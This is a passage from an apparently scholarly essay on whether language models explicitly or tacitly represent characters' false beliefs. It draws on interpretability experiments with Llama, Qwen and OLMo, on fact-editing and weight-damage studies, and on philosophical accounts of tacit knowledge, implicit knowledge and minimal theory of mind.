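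They also patched and steered only at the last position, so their experiments don't show whether the model detects the divergence there or detects it earlier, while reading, and passes the result to the last position.

They suggest that their divergence signal chooses between the stored and current values, and that a lookback then finds the right word. Both groups studied the same version of Qwen2.5-14B, so someone could test the combined mechanism directly by changing the signal and checking which ordering ID arrives at the last position.

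### Whether models keep track while they read

Studies of how models track objects also provide evidence about timing. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the boxes' contents, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If a model kept an up-to-date record of every box, a probe at the last word might be able to read the whole record. In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes for which box an object was in were less than 30% accurate on objects that the text mentioned (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%).

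The record could have been elsewhere in the text, so Tang and colleagues also probed the phrases that described each change. They could not read the updated contents of the affected boxes there either. They concluded that the models gather the relevant information only when the question makes clear what is relevant.

This method leads to mistakes that keeping a proper record should prevent. When the text says to remove an object, the model marks the word for that object as removed, largely regardless of which box the text specifies. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that telling a model to remove a hat from Box 0 would make it treat a hat in Box 3 as removed too. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of such texts, and Llama-3.1-70B made it in 49%.

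*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* only appears to conflict with this. It reports that a decoder used activations from Qwen2.5-7B to reconstruct where every object was after each sentence of a story, with 98.1% accuracy. The decoder predicted where each person was and who was holding what, then applied the rule that an object goes wherever its holder goes. But it also carried its predictions forward from one sentence to the next. A version that used the same rule but decoded each sentence's activations separately reached only 46.2%.

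The difference suggests that the activations after a sentence record what has just changed well, but record what has stayed the same poorly. A reader with access to all the sentences can work out the current state, and the model's attention heads could do the same when a question arrives. However, the main experiments used only one layer, so other layers may contain a fuller record.

Transformers can learn to keep a running record. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the order of a set of objects after every shuffle in a sequence. The models learned two methods, neither of which applies the shuffles one at a time. In one, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence, so that after *l* layers a position has combined the last 2*ˡ* shuffles. Three layers are enough for eight shuffles, and six for 64. Every position ends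 up with the current order, as program A would.

Training probably explains much of the contrast. Li and colleagues required their model to give the right order at every position, whereas a model that predicts ordinary text may never have to output an object's location. Tang and colleagues suggest that the contrast also arises because their texts name each object whenever it moves, which makes the relevant sentences easy to find later. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) adds that transformers that write text can be unreliable at tracking even simple, fully determined states.

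Models can also keep the record in writing. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained a small version of Qwen2.5 to write down the current state at intervals while it solved equations or answered questions about stories. Models that wrote down the state more often were more accurate, but they tended to carry a mistake in one written state into later steps. Program A has the same weakness, since it never rechecks its entry for Sally.

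The better guess from this evidence is that ordinary language models work out others' beliefs when asked, but most of it concerns the locations of objects and comes from models much less capable than the current best. A direct test would add several irrelevant sentences between Anne moving the object and the question, and probe for Sally's belief at each one. For comparison, the experimenter could put the question before the story, so that the text already shows that Sally's belief is needed when the model processes the story.

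### What the network carries at each stage

In Prakash's original story, where Carla fills the cup with coffee, the stages in Llama-3-70B can be classified as follows:

| Place and layers | What is explicit there | Carla's belief about the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Names and containers, 20 to 34 | Whether each is first or second | Not derivable, since the drink is missing |
| The word "coffee", 33 to 38 | The second character, container and drink go together | Derivable |
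| Last position, 34 to 52 | Second drink | Derivable with one more lookback |
| Last position, after 56 | Coffee | Only the drink is explicit |

The IDs at "coffee" count as explicit because they have vehicles that the experimenters could change separately and attention heads can read them with weighted sums. They do not specify how Carla, the cup and the coffee are related. Tang and colleagues found that models link an object to a box in much the same way when someone puts the object there, even though a box has no beliefs. So before the question is asked, the network explicitly represents the parts it needs to work out Carla's belief. The belief is derivable from those parts but not implied by them, as in program B.

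The step from what Carla did to what she believes is tacit in the attention heads that match pointers with addresses. Prakash's prompt also states the rule for this step explicitly, but the experiments do not show whether the model relies on that sentence.

The divergence signal in Qwen2.5-14B is also explicit, since later heads respond to it. It carries something like "use the stored value, not the current one". Nothing yet shows that it specifies whose stored value to use.

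### "Carla believes it is beer" or only "beer"

In Prakash's patched run, Llama answers that Carla believes the cup contains beer. The vector that caused this answer might have carried "Carla believes it is the first drink", or only "first drink". The BigToM patch supports the second reading. The vector copied there came from a story with a different character and plot, yet it still made the model name the first kind of milk. Any information it carried about that story's character's belief did not affect the answer.

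After layer 56, the vector at the last position carries information about the drink. Prakash and colleagues say this replaces the information about the character and the container. They base this on what affects the answer, and layers only add to the residual stream, so some information about Carla may remain in the vector.

Steele and colleagues examined whether the word "believes" affects how a model represents the answer. Their texts stated that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The slice that controlled the colour did not carry the distinction between belief and reality, but a second slice at the last position did. When they copied this second slice from a text about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched between Anna's colour and the real one in every case, and never became the colour from the other text. Removing the slice from an ordinary run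 of OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero.

The network therefore has explicit signals for "belief, not reality" and for "blue", but Steele and colleagues did not find a signal that combines them into "Anna believes it is blue". Their texts had only one believer, so the "belief, not reality" signal may not identify Anna.

By Kirsh's fourth condition, what a state explicitly encodes depends on what it quickly triggers. The final state in Llama triggers the word "beer", and there is no evidence that any remaining trace of Carla contributes to this, so the state should count as explicitly encoding only "beer". The answer is about Carla because of how the model found it and because of the question, where the states at "Carla" and "believe" still encode those words.

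Once the model has written its answer, the text contains both the question and the name of the drink. A later pass can combine them, for example to predict that Carla will be surprised when she tastes coffee. If the model ever forms a single explicit attribution of the belief, it may do so only at this point.

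## Knowledge about beliefs held in the weights

A model's weights can hold two kinds of knowledge about beliefs. One is particular attributions learned from the training text, such as that the ancient astronomer Ptolemy believed the sun circles the earth. The other is the general principle that people who miss a change keep their old belief. The weights cannot record where Sally, in one particular story, thinks her marble is.

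A model can answer a question about what Ptolemy believed from memory, but a question about a character in a new story requires a general principle about belief. The weights store a huge number of facts on top of one another, so it is unclear whether anything in them represents Ptolemy's belief in particular. The principle raises a different doubt, because a model's answers might agree with it even if nothing in the model corresponds to it.

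### Whether a stored belief is separate from the others

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism, and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that some neural networks store information in a way that is incompatible with having separate beliefs. They said that people ordinarily take beliefs and desires to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing behaviour and other mental states, a definition Frances Egan quotes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. A discrete belief can come or go while the others stay the same. It can also cause an action while other beliefs that would have led to the same action play no part. In one of their examples, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to see her research assistant, and believes she can do both at her office. She may go there for only one of these reasons, and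 people assume there is a fact about which one it was.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether 16 simple propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained a second network of the same design on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and nobody could match any of the differences to the extra proposition. In both networks, each answer depended on many weights and each weight contributed to many answers. They argued that it therefore made no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs or about fish had caused a particular output. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs of the kind that common sense describes.

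Stich later restated the conclusion as applying to certain sorts of network model, so it does not automatically extend to transformers. Egan adds that arguments of this kind treat everyday talk about beliefs as a theory that science could replace. Dispositionalists, who think such talk only describes patterns in what people do and say, can accept all the claims about the two networks and still talk about beliefs.

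The argument is about lasting beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues did not accept patterns of activation as beliefs, because the patterns disappear when the network processes something else, whereas people keep their beliefs while they think about other things. This is a problem for the attribution to Ptolemy, which a model has to retain between conversations, but not for the attribution to Sally, which only has to last as long as the story.

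The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks, because training normally starts from random weights, so even two networks trained on the same propositions would end up with different weights. Comparing one network before and after a single change would be fairer.

One belief stored in a network can change without changing the others, even if all the weights are shared, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. A positive output means that an astronomer believed the sun circles the earth, and a negative output means that he believed the earth circles the sun. The input is (1, 1) for Ptolemy, (1, −1) for Copernicus and (1, 0) for Tycho Brahe, who agreed with Ptolemy about the sun.

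| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Ptolemy | Copernicus | Tycho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| After subtracting 4 from both weights | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −3 |

Both weights contribute to the answers about Ptolemy and Copernicus, and the edit changes both weights. It reverses the answer about Ptolemy but leaves the answer about Copernicus exactly the same. So beliefs can be separable even when every weight contributes to every answer. The edit does change the answer about Tycho, because his input partly overlaps with Ptolemy's. With two inputs, at most two questions can avoid overlapping with each other. A large model has thousands of inputs to each layer but stores far more facts than that, so some interference is likely.

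### Locating and editing facts

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes how Meng and colleagues made such edits in real language models in 2022. They first looked for the places where a model retrieves a fact. They corrupted the activations until the model no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" correctly, then restored the original activations at one place after another until the right answer returned. The important places included the MLP modules in the middle layers, the parts of those layers other than the attention heads.

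Meng and colleagues proposed that these modules work like a store of keys and values. The vector for "Eiffel Tower" is a key *k*, and a weight matrix *W* turns it into a value *v* = *Wk*, which carries properties such as the tower's location. To make the same key produce a new value *v*′, an experimenter can replace *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *v*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*·*k*),

where *u* is a vector that the experimenter chooses. For any other key *j*, the output changes by (*v*′ − *v*)(*u*·*j*)/(*u*·*k*), which is zero if *j* is at right angles to *u*. The edit to Ptolemy's belief is a case of this formula, with *u* = (1, 1). Meng and colleagues chose *u* to disturb other keys as little as possible.

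The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model also generated text in which someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. This is some evidence that the edit changed more than the response to one string of words.

Budding also gives reasons for caution. Some edits failed to carry over, and some affected unrelated facts. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits at other layers succeeded about as well as edits at the layers that tracing had identified. A successful edit therefore does not show that the original fact was stored where the edit was made. The edit may add something that outweighs the old fact without removing it, or the network may store the same fact in several layers. The evidence also comes from GPT-J, which is much weaker than current models,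 and Budding leaves open whether it holds for newer ones.

Editing therefore addresses only part of the 1990 argument. It suggests that a stored fact can be changed more or less independently of others, which is one requirement for being "functionally discrete". The example of Alice adds another requirement. Suppose a model has learned that Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the universe, and separately that he believed the sun circles it. Either fact could lead to the right answer about the sun. If the facts are discrete, an experimenter should be able to disable each one alone and find out which the model used.

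Budding's examples are about landmarks and capital cities, but representing someone's belief requires more than representing facts like these. A key for "Ptolemy" might retrieve "sun circles earth" only because the words often occur together, without specifying that he believed it. To test for this, an experimenter could edit the attribution and check whether the model's outputs change for what Ptolemy would predict about eclipses, but not for the solar system itself or Copernicus's views.

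### Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies wanted to define a way of knowing a rule that requires more than conforming to it but less than storing it. Budding illustrates conformity with a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers might fit a rule about ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and a rule about pupils equally well, so the fit alone does not determine which rule the network follows. Tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, requires a single internal cause behind all the answers that the rule covers, but no stored statement of the rule.

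Davies set three constraints:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, they also share a cause, "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that fit the pattern have some physical property in common, and this property is what sets the shared cause to work.

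Davies's notion of tacit knowledge is stricter than Dennett's notion of tacit representation because it requires causal systematicity. Suppose engineers built a calculator with a separate circuit for every sum. It would conform to the rules of arithmetic by design, as Dennett's calculator does, but its answers would have no common cause, so it would have no tacit knowledge of addition in Davies's sense. Experimenters can test this difference. Interfering with a common cause should change all the answers that depend on it, whereas interfering with one separate circuit should change only one answer. Davies can therefore reply to W. V. Quine's objection to Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar that behaviour cannot settle which of several rules a speaker follows when they all fit the behaviour equally well.

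Davies himself thought that networks with distributed representations could not meet the third constraint. Such a network might use one pattern of activity for the coffee in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one for the coffee in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs would have no property in common. Budding replies that inputs need not share an identical property if the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, places those with similar meanings close together, so that the network can process them in the same way.

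A transformer partly avoids Davies's objection without this concession, because its embedding layer gives the token "coffee" the same vector in both phrases, and differences due to context appear only in later layers. But neither closeness nor identical tokens are enough for the principle about missed changes. "Sally watched Anne" and "Sally never watched Anne" are close in wording but require different answers. "Sally was asleep" and "the letter to Sally got lost" have little in common but may require the same answer. If these inputs share a property that engages a common cause, the network has to compute that property after the embedding layer.

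Budding considers causal systematicity largely satisfied because Meng's edits carried over to paraphrases. If one edit changes the answers to many differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower, those answers probably share a cause. She calls this evidence preliminary. Because it concerns single facts, it does not show that a network tacitly knows any principle that covers many people and objects.

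Budding also discusses whether "knowledge" is the right word. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require the concept of a capital, whereas a speaker can tacitly know a rule of grammar without the concepts to state it. Tacit knowledge is also usually available for only one kind of task, such as forming sentences, while a belief can serve many purposes. Budding sets these objections aside because she is mainly interested in the causes of a model's behaviour, but they are central for a representationalist, whose standard is about content and use.

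Budding also distinguishes two meanings of "tacit". A rule can be tacit because people need special tools to find it in the network, or because the structure behind it cannot be described in terms of meaning, even in principle. A rule that is tacit in the first sense may still count as explicit in the second, if its structure can be described that way. The observer's effort should not matter here, because Dennett and Kirsh both define explicitness by what the system itself can read.

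### A common cause for missed changes

The principle about missed changes covers Sally and the marble, Noor and the oat milk, and any number of unwritten stories. By Davies's criterion, a model tacitly knows this principle only if one state or mechanism causes its correct answers to all of them. Disabling that mechanism should make the model give the object's real location in every kind of false-belief story. The model should still answer correctly when the character saw the change or when the question is about reality. If the model had instead memorised the common types of story, disabling one mechanism would make it fail on only one type.

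The common cause must also be reasonably specific. Every answer passes through the model's last layer, but that does not make the last layer tacit knowledge of the principle. Budding therefore requires that the common cause play no part in answers outside the pattern.

The best candidate so far is the divergence signal that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B, which directs the model towards a stored value instead of the current one. The signal also affects answers about old photographs and copied lists, so it is shared too widely to meet Budding's requirement of specificity if the pattern is "people who miss a change keep their old belief". It fits the requirement better if the pattern is "a copy keeps its old content when its source changes". On this evidence, the model has tacit knowledge about copies and applies it to people.

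To apply the principle to people, the model must also detect that someone missed the change. Prakash and colleagues traced a lookback mechanism that uses sentences about who can see whom, so it could supply this step for their stories. Their experiments do not test whether the same mechanism works for a character who was asleep, looked away or never got a letter. Only such a test could show that one mechanism underlies the whole principle.

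The rule could also be cruder than the principle. Claude answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest, although it was in plain sight elsewhere, which fits the rule "people who were away keep their old belief". An experimenter with access to a model that makes this mistake could check whether the same mechanism produces the right answer about Sally and the wrong one about Adu. If it does, by Davies's criterion, that would be evidence that the model knows the cruder rule rather than the principle.

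### Damaging a few weights

A different approach is to damage weights and see which abilities suffer. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched 15 open models for weights that matter especially for theory of mind. For each weight *θᵢ*, they estimated how much a small change would affect performance on theory-of-mind stories:

sensitivity of *θᵢ* = average over stories of (∂*loss*/∂*θᵢ*)².

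The researchers selected the most sensitive weights, excluded those that were also important for predicting ordinary text, and replaced each remaining one with the average of the other weights in its matrix. In some models, damaging as little as 0.001% of the weights noticeably lowered performance, which would be about 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. Damaging the same number of weights at random had no such effect.

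The test stories included false-belief stories and control versions in which the character saw the change, the label was correct, or nothing moved. Wu and colleagues report eight scores for each model, two for false-belief stories and six for controls. The table shows the average for each group.

| Model | False belief, before → after | Controls, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0% → 26.0% | 63.3% → 56.7% |
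| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.8% → 80.0% | 55.2% → 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8% → 18.8% | 72.9% → 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% → 33.8% | 46.2% → 39.6% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67.3% → 67.8% | 60.0% → 62.0% |

If the damaged weights embodied the principle about missed changes, the false-belief scores should have fallen and the control scores should have stayed about the same. Only Llama-3-8B came close to this pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B both scores fell a long way, and in the two instruction-tuned models the false-belief scores rose while the control scores fell. Wu and colleagues reported results only for the amount of damage that lowered each model's overall score the most, which makes the declines look larger than is typical.

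The models were already unreliable before the damage. When a character watched the object move, undamaged Llama-3-8B answered correctly only 23.5% of the time. A model that so often fails to account for what a character saw may not have had a general principle of belief tracking for the damage to remove.

Wu and colleagues traced the effect to how the models encode word positions. All the models except Jamba use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the word's position, so that the product of a query and a key reflects the distance between their words. The sensitive weights were concentrated in the parts of the queries and keys where this encoding produces the strongest activity. Attention heads also tend to put surplus attention on the first token of a text, and damaging the sensitive weights weakened this tendency. In the tenth layer, the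 damage shifted more than 30% of these concentrations of attention, so some heads attended to commas instead of words.

The damaged models were also worse at copying long passages, and most scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In Llama-3-8B, the error measure for predicting ordinary text rose by about a fifth. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, said in a Stevens Institute of Technology announcement that models use their patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs" and make social inferences. The results support the part of this claim about word positions. A model that cannot track who did what, and in what order, will answer many questions wrongly, including those about beliefs.

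Damaging weights can impair a network's performance on false-belief tasks even if those weights hold no knowledge about beliefs, just as cutting the wire to a calculator's display stops it from showing a sum even though the wire does not embody the rules of addition. A stronger experiment would compare the weights that matter for false beliefs with weights selected in the same way for an equally long and difficult story without beliefs. If damaging each set impaired only its own task, the weights selected for false beliefs would plausibly hold knowledge about beliefs.

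Researchers can also look for units that respond especially strongly to material about minds, a method called functional localisation. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used this method in *On Emergent Social World Models* to compare theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They report evidence that models integrate the two abilities instead of developing them in isolation. General knowledge about minds would explain this overlap, but so would shared mechanisms for careful reading.

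### Whether a tacit rule is more than a disposition

Suppose someone did find a common cause behind a model's answers to all stories about missed changes. William Ramsey, who co-wrote the 1990 paper, later denied that such a cause would be a representation. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he complains that people now describe any architecture that causes a system's performance as encoding what the system knows. On that usage, he writes, a theory of the mind without representations becomes almost inconceivable, because every theory has to include some architecture. The claim that minds work by representation could then no longer turn out false.

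Ramsey asks what a supposed representation does in a system that makes it a representation. He calls this the job description challenge and separates it from the question of where a representation gets its content. A compass needle gets its content from its dependence on magnetic north, but to explain how it serves as a representation, one must also explain how someone uses it to find a direction. A theory of inner representations likewise has to explain how the system uses them, without assuming an inner person who reads them.

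He applies the challenge to weights in a later chapter, *Tacit representation and its problems*. Weights cause a network to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and he thinks that saying they tacitly represent a rule adds nothing to this description. On this view, saying that a model tacitly represents that people keep their old beliefs would only mean that it is disposed to answer "basket" when Sally was out of the room, "oat milk" when Noor missed the swap, and so on.

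Davies's criterion partly answers this. Two models could have the same disposition, one from a single mechanism and the other from a thousand memorised cases. They would respond differently to damage and to unfamiliar stories, so we learn something from finding tacit knowledge in Davies's sense that we could not learn from the disposition alone. But Ramsey could grant all of this. A car's starter motor is a common cause of its starting on hot days and cold ones, yet it does not represent a rule about starting cars. Davies's requirement of meaning does not answer this objection, because it applies to the inputs and outputs, and Budding explicitly allows common causes that have no meaning of their own.

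Ramsey's objection therefore defeats the claim that the principle is a representation, but the principle can still be useful as an explanation. In program B, for example, the procedure explains how B gets from its records to an explicit attribution, while the records and the attribution are the representations.

### Knowledge that no feature stands for

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used Dennett's idea of tacit representation to criticise the common assumption that language models represent everything they know as directions in their activations. Each direction, or feature, is supposed to have a simple meaning that people can understand. If the assumption were true, a complete list of features would be a complete description of the model. Smith accepted that models represent many things this way but saw no good reason to think that they represent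 everything this way.

One of his examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may choose one move over another because a search many moves ahead found that the first led to better positions on average. The program has to record which move it chose, but the reasons for the choice are spread over the whole search and may not be written down anywhere. Bacteria are a simpler case. They behave in ways that tend to maximise their number of descendants, but they have no inner state that represents that goal.

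A feature may also explain less about a model's computation than it seems to. If a researcher finds a direction that is active whenever a text is in Arabic, the feature might respond only to the alphabet or also to grammar, and the direction alone does not show which. Similarly, a direction that meant "Sally's belief is out of date" would not show whether the model inferred this from what Sally saw or only from the word "left".

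The chess example is a limited guide to language models. AlphaZero's search is a separate program that runs the network repeatedly, and Lewis Smith did not expect to find a literal search of that kind inside a language model's weights. The example proves only that a system can behave as if it had reasons that no part of it explicitly represents. Whether a transformer handles beliefs this way is an empirical question, and the experiments on Llama and Qwen found explicit signals for several of the steps.

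Lewis Smith later thought his essay had been too cautious and should have called the assumption wrong outright. He thought one objection probably refuted the version in which every feature has a simple meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how that feature gets its meaning, and adding another feature raises the same problem. He thought it more defensible to say that models compute mainly with directions, whether or not people can interpret them.

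If researchers catalogued every feature in a model and found none for "people who miss a change keep their old belief", the model could still apply the principle through its weights. To find out whether it did, they would have to look for a common cause behind the answers that fit the principle, as Davies's criterion requires. If they found only separate shortcuts that happened to give the right answers, the knowledge would be tacit in Dennett's broad sense but not in Davies's.

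## Which parts of a belief attribution are explicit

"Sally believes the marble is in the basket" has three parts: an agent (Sally), an attitude (believing) and a content (that the marble is in the basket). A system could have a vehicle for one part and not for another. In language models, researchers have found signals for characters and for the things they have beliefs about, but the signal closest to "believes" also responds to old photographs, so it is not specific to belief. Because its parts differ, an attribution as a whole may be neither explicit nor tacit.

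### What knowledge can leave implicit

In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, the psychologists Dienes and Perner (1998) start from ordinary speech. Someone who calls a man a bachelor is committed to his being unmarried without mentioning it. This is a supporting fact, one that must be true for the explicit statement to be true.

They analyse knowledge in the same way. A person who sees and recognises a cat has an inner representation with the content "this is a cat". It counts as knowledge because the person uses it as a record of how things are and not, for example, as a goal. No part of the representation stands for knowing or for the person who knows. Both are implicit in its use. In the thought "I know that this is a cat", the person, the knowing and the content are all explicit.

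Information that lies only in how a system uses a representation is closer to what Dennett called tacit. It is not implicit in his sense, because nothing about knowing follows logically from "this is a cat".

Dienes and Perner also say that a system represents a fact explicitly only if it can be in at least two states, one for the fact and another for its negation or for leaving the matter open. A system that treats everything in its memory as true has no state that means "this is not a fact", so the factuality of what it stores remains implicit.

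The content of a belief has several parts, and a representation can make some of them explicit without the others. In the philosopher Peter Strawson's game, a player calls out "cat" or "dog" when an animal appears. When the player calls "cat", listeners learn that this animal is a cat, but the word expresses only the property of being a cat. A fuller representation also picks out the animal and represents it as having that property. A still fuller one marks whether this is a fact and when it holds. Dienes and Perner argue that making the later parts explicit requires the earlier ones to be explicit, and that making the attitude explicit requires explicit content.

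This ordering applies only within a single representation. Someone could know that there is some fact involving cats, and separately have an active representation of "cat", without knowing, even implicitly, that this animal is a cat.

### From one's own knowledge to Sally's belief

Dienes and Perner analysed what a person knows, and extending their analysis to the beliefs she attributes to others goes beyond their proposal. From her own point of view, every fact is something she knows, so she can go straight from "the marble is in the box" to "I know that the marble is in the box". But she cannot go straight to "Sally believes that the marble is in the box", because Sally's belief may be false.

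She also cannot store "the marble is in the basket" as a plain fact, or she would look for it there herself. Dienes and Perner discuss a similar problem with pretending. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone must not store "this is a telephone" as a fact. Keeping it in a separate store for pretence might be enough to play the game, but to know what she is pretending, the child needs a representation among her facts that is marked as not true in reality. For the same reason, they hold that a theory of mind requires explicit factuality.

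Explicit factuality separates Sally's belief from reality, but not from her hopes or from Anne's beliefs. The requirement of contrasting states can be extended to give a test for each part:

| Part | Explicit if the system has a state that would be different if |
|---|---|
| Agent: Sally | Anne had the belief instead |
| Attitude: believes | Sally only hoped that the marble was in the basket |
| Content: the marble is in the basket | Sally believed that it was in the box |

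The system also has to join the parts of the attribution. If Sally believes the marble is in the basket and Anne believes it is in the box, active states for "Sally", "Anne", "believes", "basket" and "box" are not enough to represent who believes what.

### Thoughts that concern what they do not represent

A belief attribution can include a part that has no vehicle. John Perry argued in "Thought without Representation" (1986) that a thought can concern something that it does not represent. He imagined people in an isolated place, Z-land, who never travel, never hear from anywhere else and have no name for where they live. When one of them thinks "it's raining", the thought is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but nothing in the thought stands for Z-land. The Z-landers do not need to represent the place because they only ever deal with rain there. If they began to receive weather reports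 from other places, they would have to represent which place each report was about.

A system that tracked only one person's beliefs would not need to mark whose beliefs they were. Its state "marble in the basket" could represent Sally's belief because the system used it only to predict what Sally would do. If the system also had to track Anne's beliefs, it would need to mark whose belief each state represented.

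*The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* disputes Perry's account. It argues that "it's raining" expresses only that it is raining, with no location, and that listeners look for a location because they care where the rain is falling. By analogy, a state that means "in the basket" might have nothing to do with Sally's belief until someone reads it as an answer about her. Esnaola cautions that, in Perry's terms, a representation can be about something and also concern it, so a state that concerns Sally might also represent her.

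### Tracking beliefs without the concept of belief

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what someone could represent, other than beliefs, to keep track of beliefs. In their analogy, a person who has never heard of toxins can avoid many of them by rejecting food that smells foul. They look for something that could stand in for belief as the smell stands in for toxicity.

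Their answer is a relation they call registration. An agent encounters an object when it is near enough, well enough lit and not hidden behind a barrier. She registers the object at a location if that is where she most recently encountered it. Two principles connect registration with action:

- To succeed in an action directed at an object, an agent must register the object where it really is.
- An agent acts as if the object were where she registers it, even if it has moved.

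Unlike Program B, which wrote down what Sally believed before it answered, a system with a minimal theory of mind predicts what she will do from where she last encountered the marble, without attributing a belief to her. It represents Registers(Sally, marble, basket) and predicts that she will go to the basket. The agent, the object and the location are explicit, but a simpler relation, registration, replaces belief. Butterfill and Apperly think such a system is unlikely to represent the theory's principles explicitly.

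Registration can be incorrect, as a belief can be false, but it differs from belief when someone makes a mistake about identity. In their example, Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore but does not know that Charly is Samantha, so he may keep looking for Samantha elsewhere. Registration is a relation to a person, whatever name she goes by. If Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. A system that tracked only registration could not explain why Mitch keeps searching.

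This would be a less reliable test for a language model. A model might look up whatever the story connects with the words "Mitch" and "Samantha", find no location, and correctly answer that Mitch does not know where Samantha is. It could do this without representing his mistake, simply because the names are different. An experimenter would also need a version in which Mitch learns that both names refer to Samantha and should therefore stop looking elsewhere.

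A system that doesn't represent beliefs can still represent other things. *The Many Problems of Representation*, an overview by Dienes and Perner, makes a similar point about people running to catch a ball. They may not need to represent the ball's path, but they do represent the angle at which they look up at it. Likewise, a system with a minimal theory of mind represents something about Sally, though not her belief.

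### Simulation and tacit theory

Another way to predict what Sally will do is to imagine being in her position. In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols explain that Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman think we use ourselves as a model of the other person, and deny that we predict one another mainly by using an inner theory of psychology. To predict Sally, an observer imagines having put the marble in the basket, having left the room and wanting the marble back. The observer then uses their own decision-making to choose what to do, and attributes that decision to Sally.

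The content of the belief is explicit in this process, because the simulator entertains the thought that the marble is in the basket. The principle that people act on their beliefs is not explicit, because the simulator's decision-making conforms to it without consulting any statement of it. She can also imagine Sally's position without a representation of Sally or of believing, just as the child can play pretend without a representation of pretending. She needs those representations when she attributes the result to Sally.

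According to the rival view, the theory theory, people predict one another by using a body of knowledge about minds. Davies (1994) remarks that opposition to this view unites the supporters of simulation. But if the knowledge can be tacit, the two views may be hard to tell apart. A simulator uses the same decision-making mechanism to predict Sally, Noor and everyone else. By Davies's criterion, this common cause of its predictions could amount to tacit knowledge of how beliefs lead to actions, in which case simulation would be one way of using a tacit theory.

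Robins attributes this "threat of collapse" to Dennett and Jane Heal, among others. Davies and Stone argue against the conclusion from the theory theory side in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*, and Goldman argues against it from the simulation side.

The answer may depend on what is being simulated. Ravenscroft, in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, sees little risk of collapse when people simulate theoretical reasoning (reasoning about what is true). He sees a very great risk when they simulate practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do), if David Hume is right that actions come from desires combined with beliefs.

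The Sally story suggests why the two might differ. Suppose a simulator reasons on Sally's behalf that the marble is in the basket and the basket is in the kitchen, so the marble is in the kitchen. The rule behind this step is about places, and the simulator could also use it to find its own marbles. But to predict where Sally will look, the simulator has to combine a wish for the marble with a belief about the basket in its decision-making. It then conforms to the rule that people do what they think will get them what they want, which is part of any theory of how minds work.

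### The attitude in a transformer

Prakash and colleagues found ordering IDs in Llama-3-70B, which give the agent and the content of a belief separate vehicles. The agent's ID carries little information because it distinguishes characters only by their order, but the model can match it with the character's name.

The attitude is harder to find. The divergence signal that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B contrasts a stored value with the current one, and it does this for photographs and copied Python lists as well as beliefs. In Dienes and Perner's terms, this looks more like explicit factuality than an explicit attitude. They hold that people also need explicit factuality to understand pictures and changes over time, so it is unsurprising that beliefs and photographs would share such a signal. The signal that Steele and colleagues found separates Anna's belief from reality, but a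 general marker of factuality could do that too.

Human brains may have a region more specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues note that the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs, though some studies question this. They did not identify an equivalent in Qwen, but their experiments do not rule one out.

The model's answers do not establish which parts of a belief attribution are explicit either. The experimenters told it to reply with only the location, so "Elm Avenue" is like a move in Strawson's naming game. A reader learns where Alice will go, but the answer makes only the place explicit.

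One interpretation of these findings is that the attitude is tacit. On this view, the signal for a stored value has different effects depending on whether the question is about Alice or a photograph, and believing consists in how the model uses that value when the question is about Alice. In Perry's terms, the state concerns a belief without representing one.

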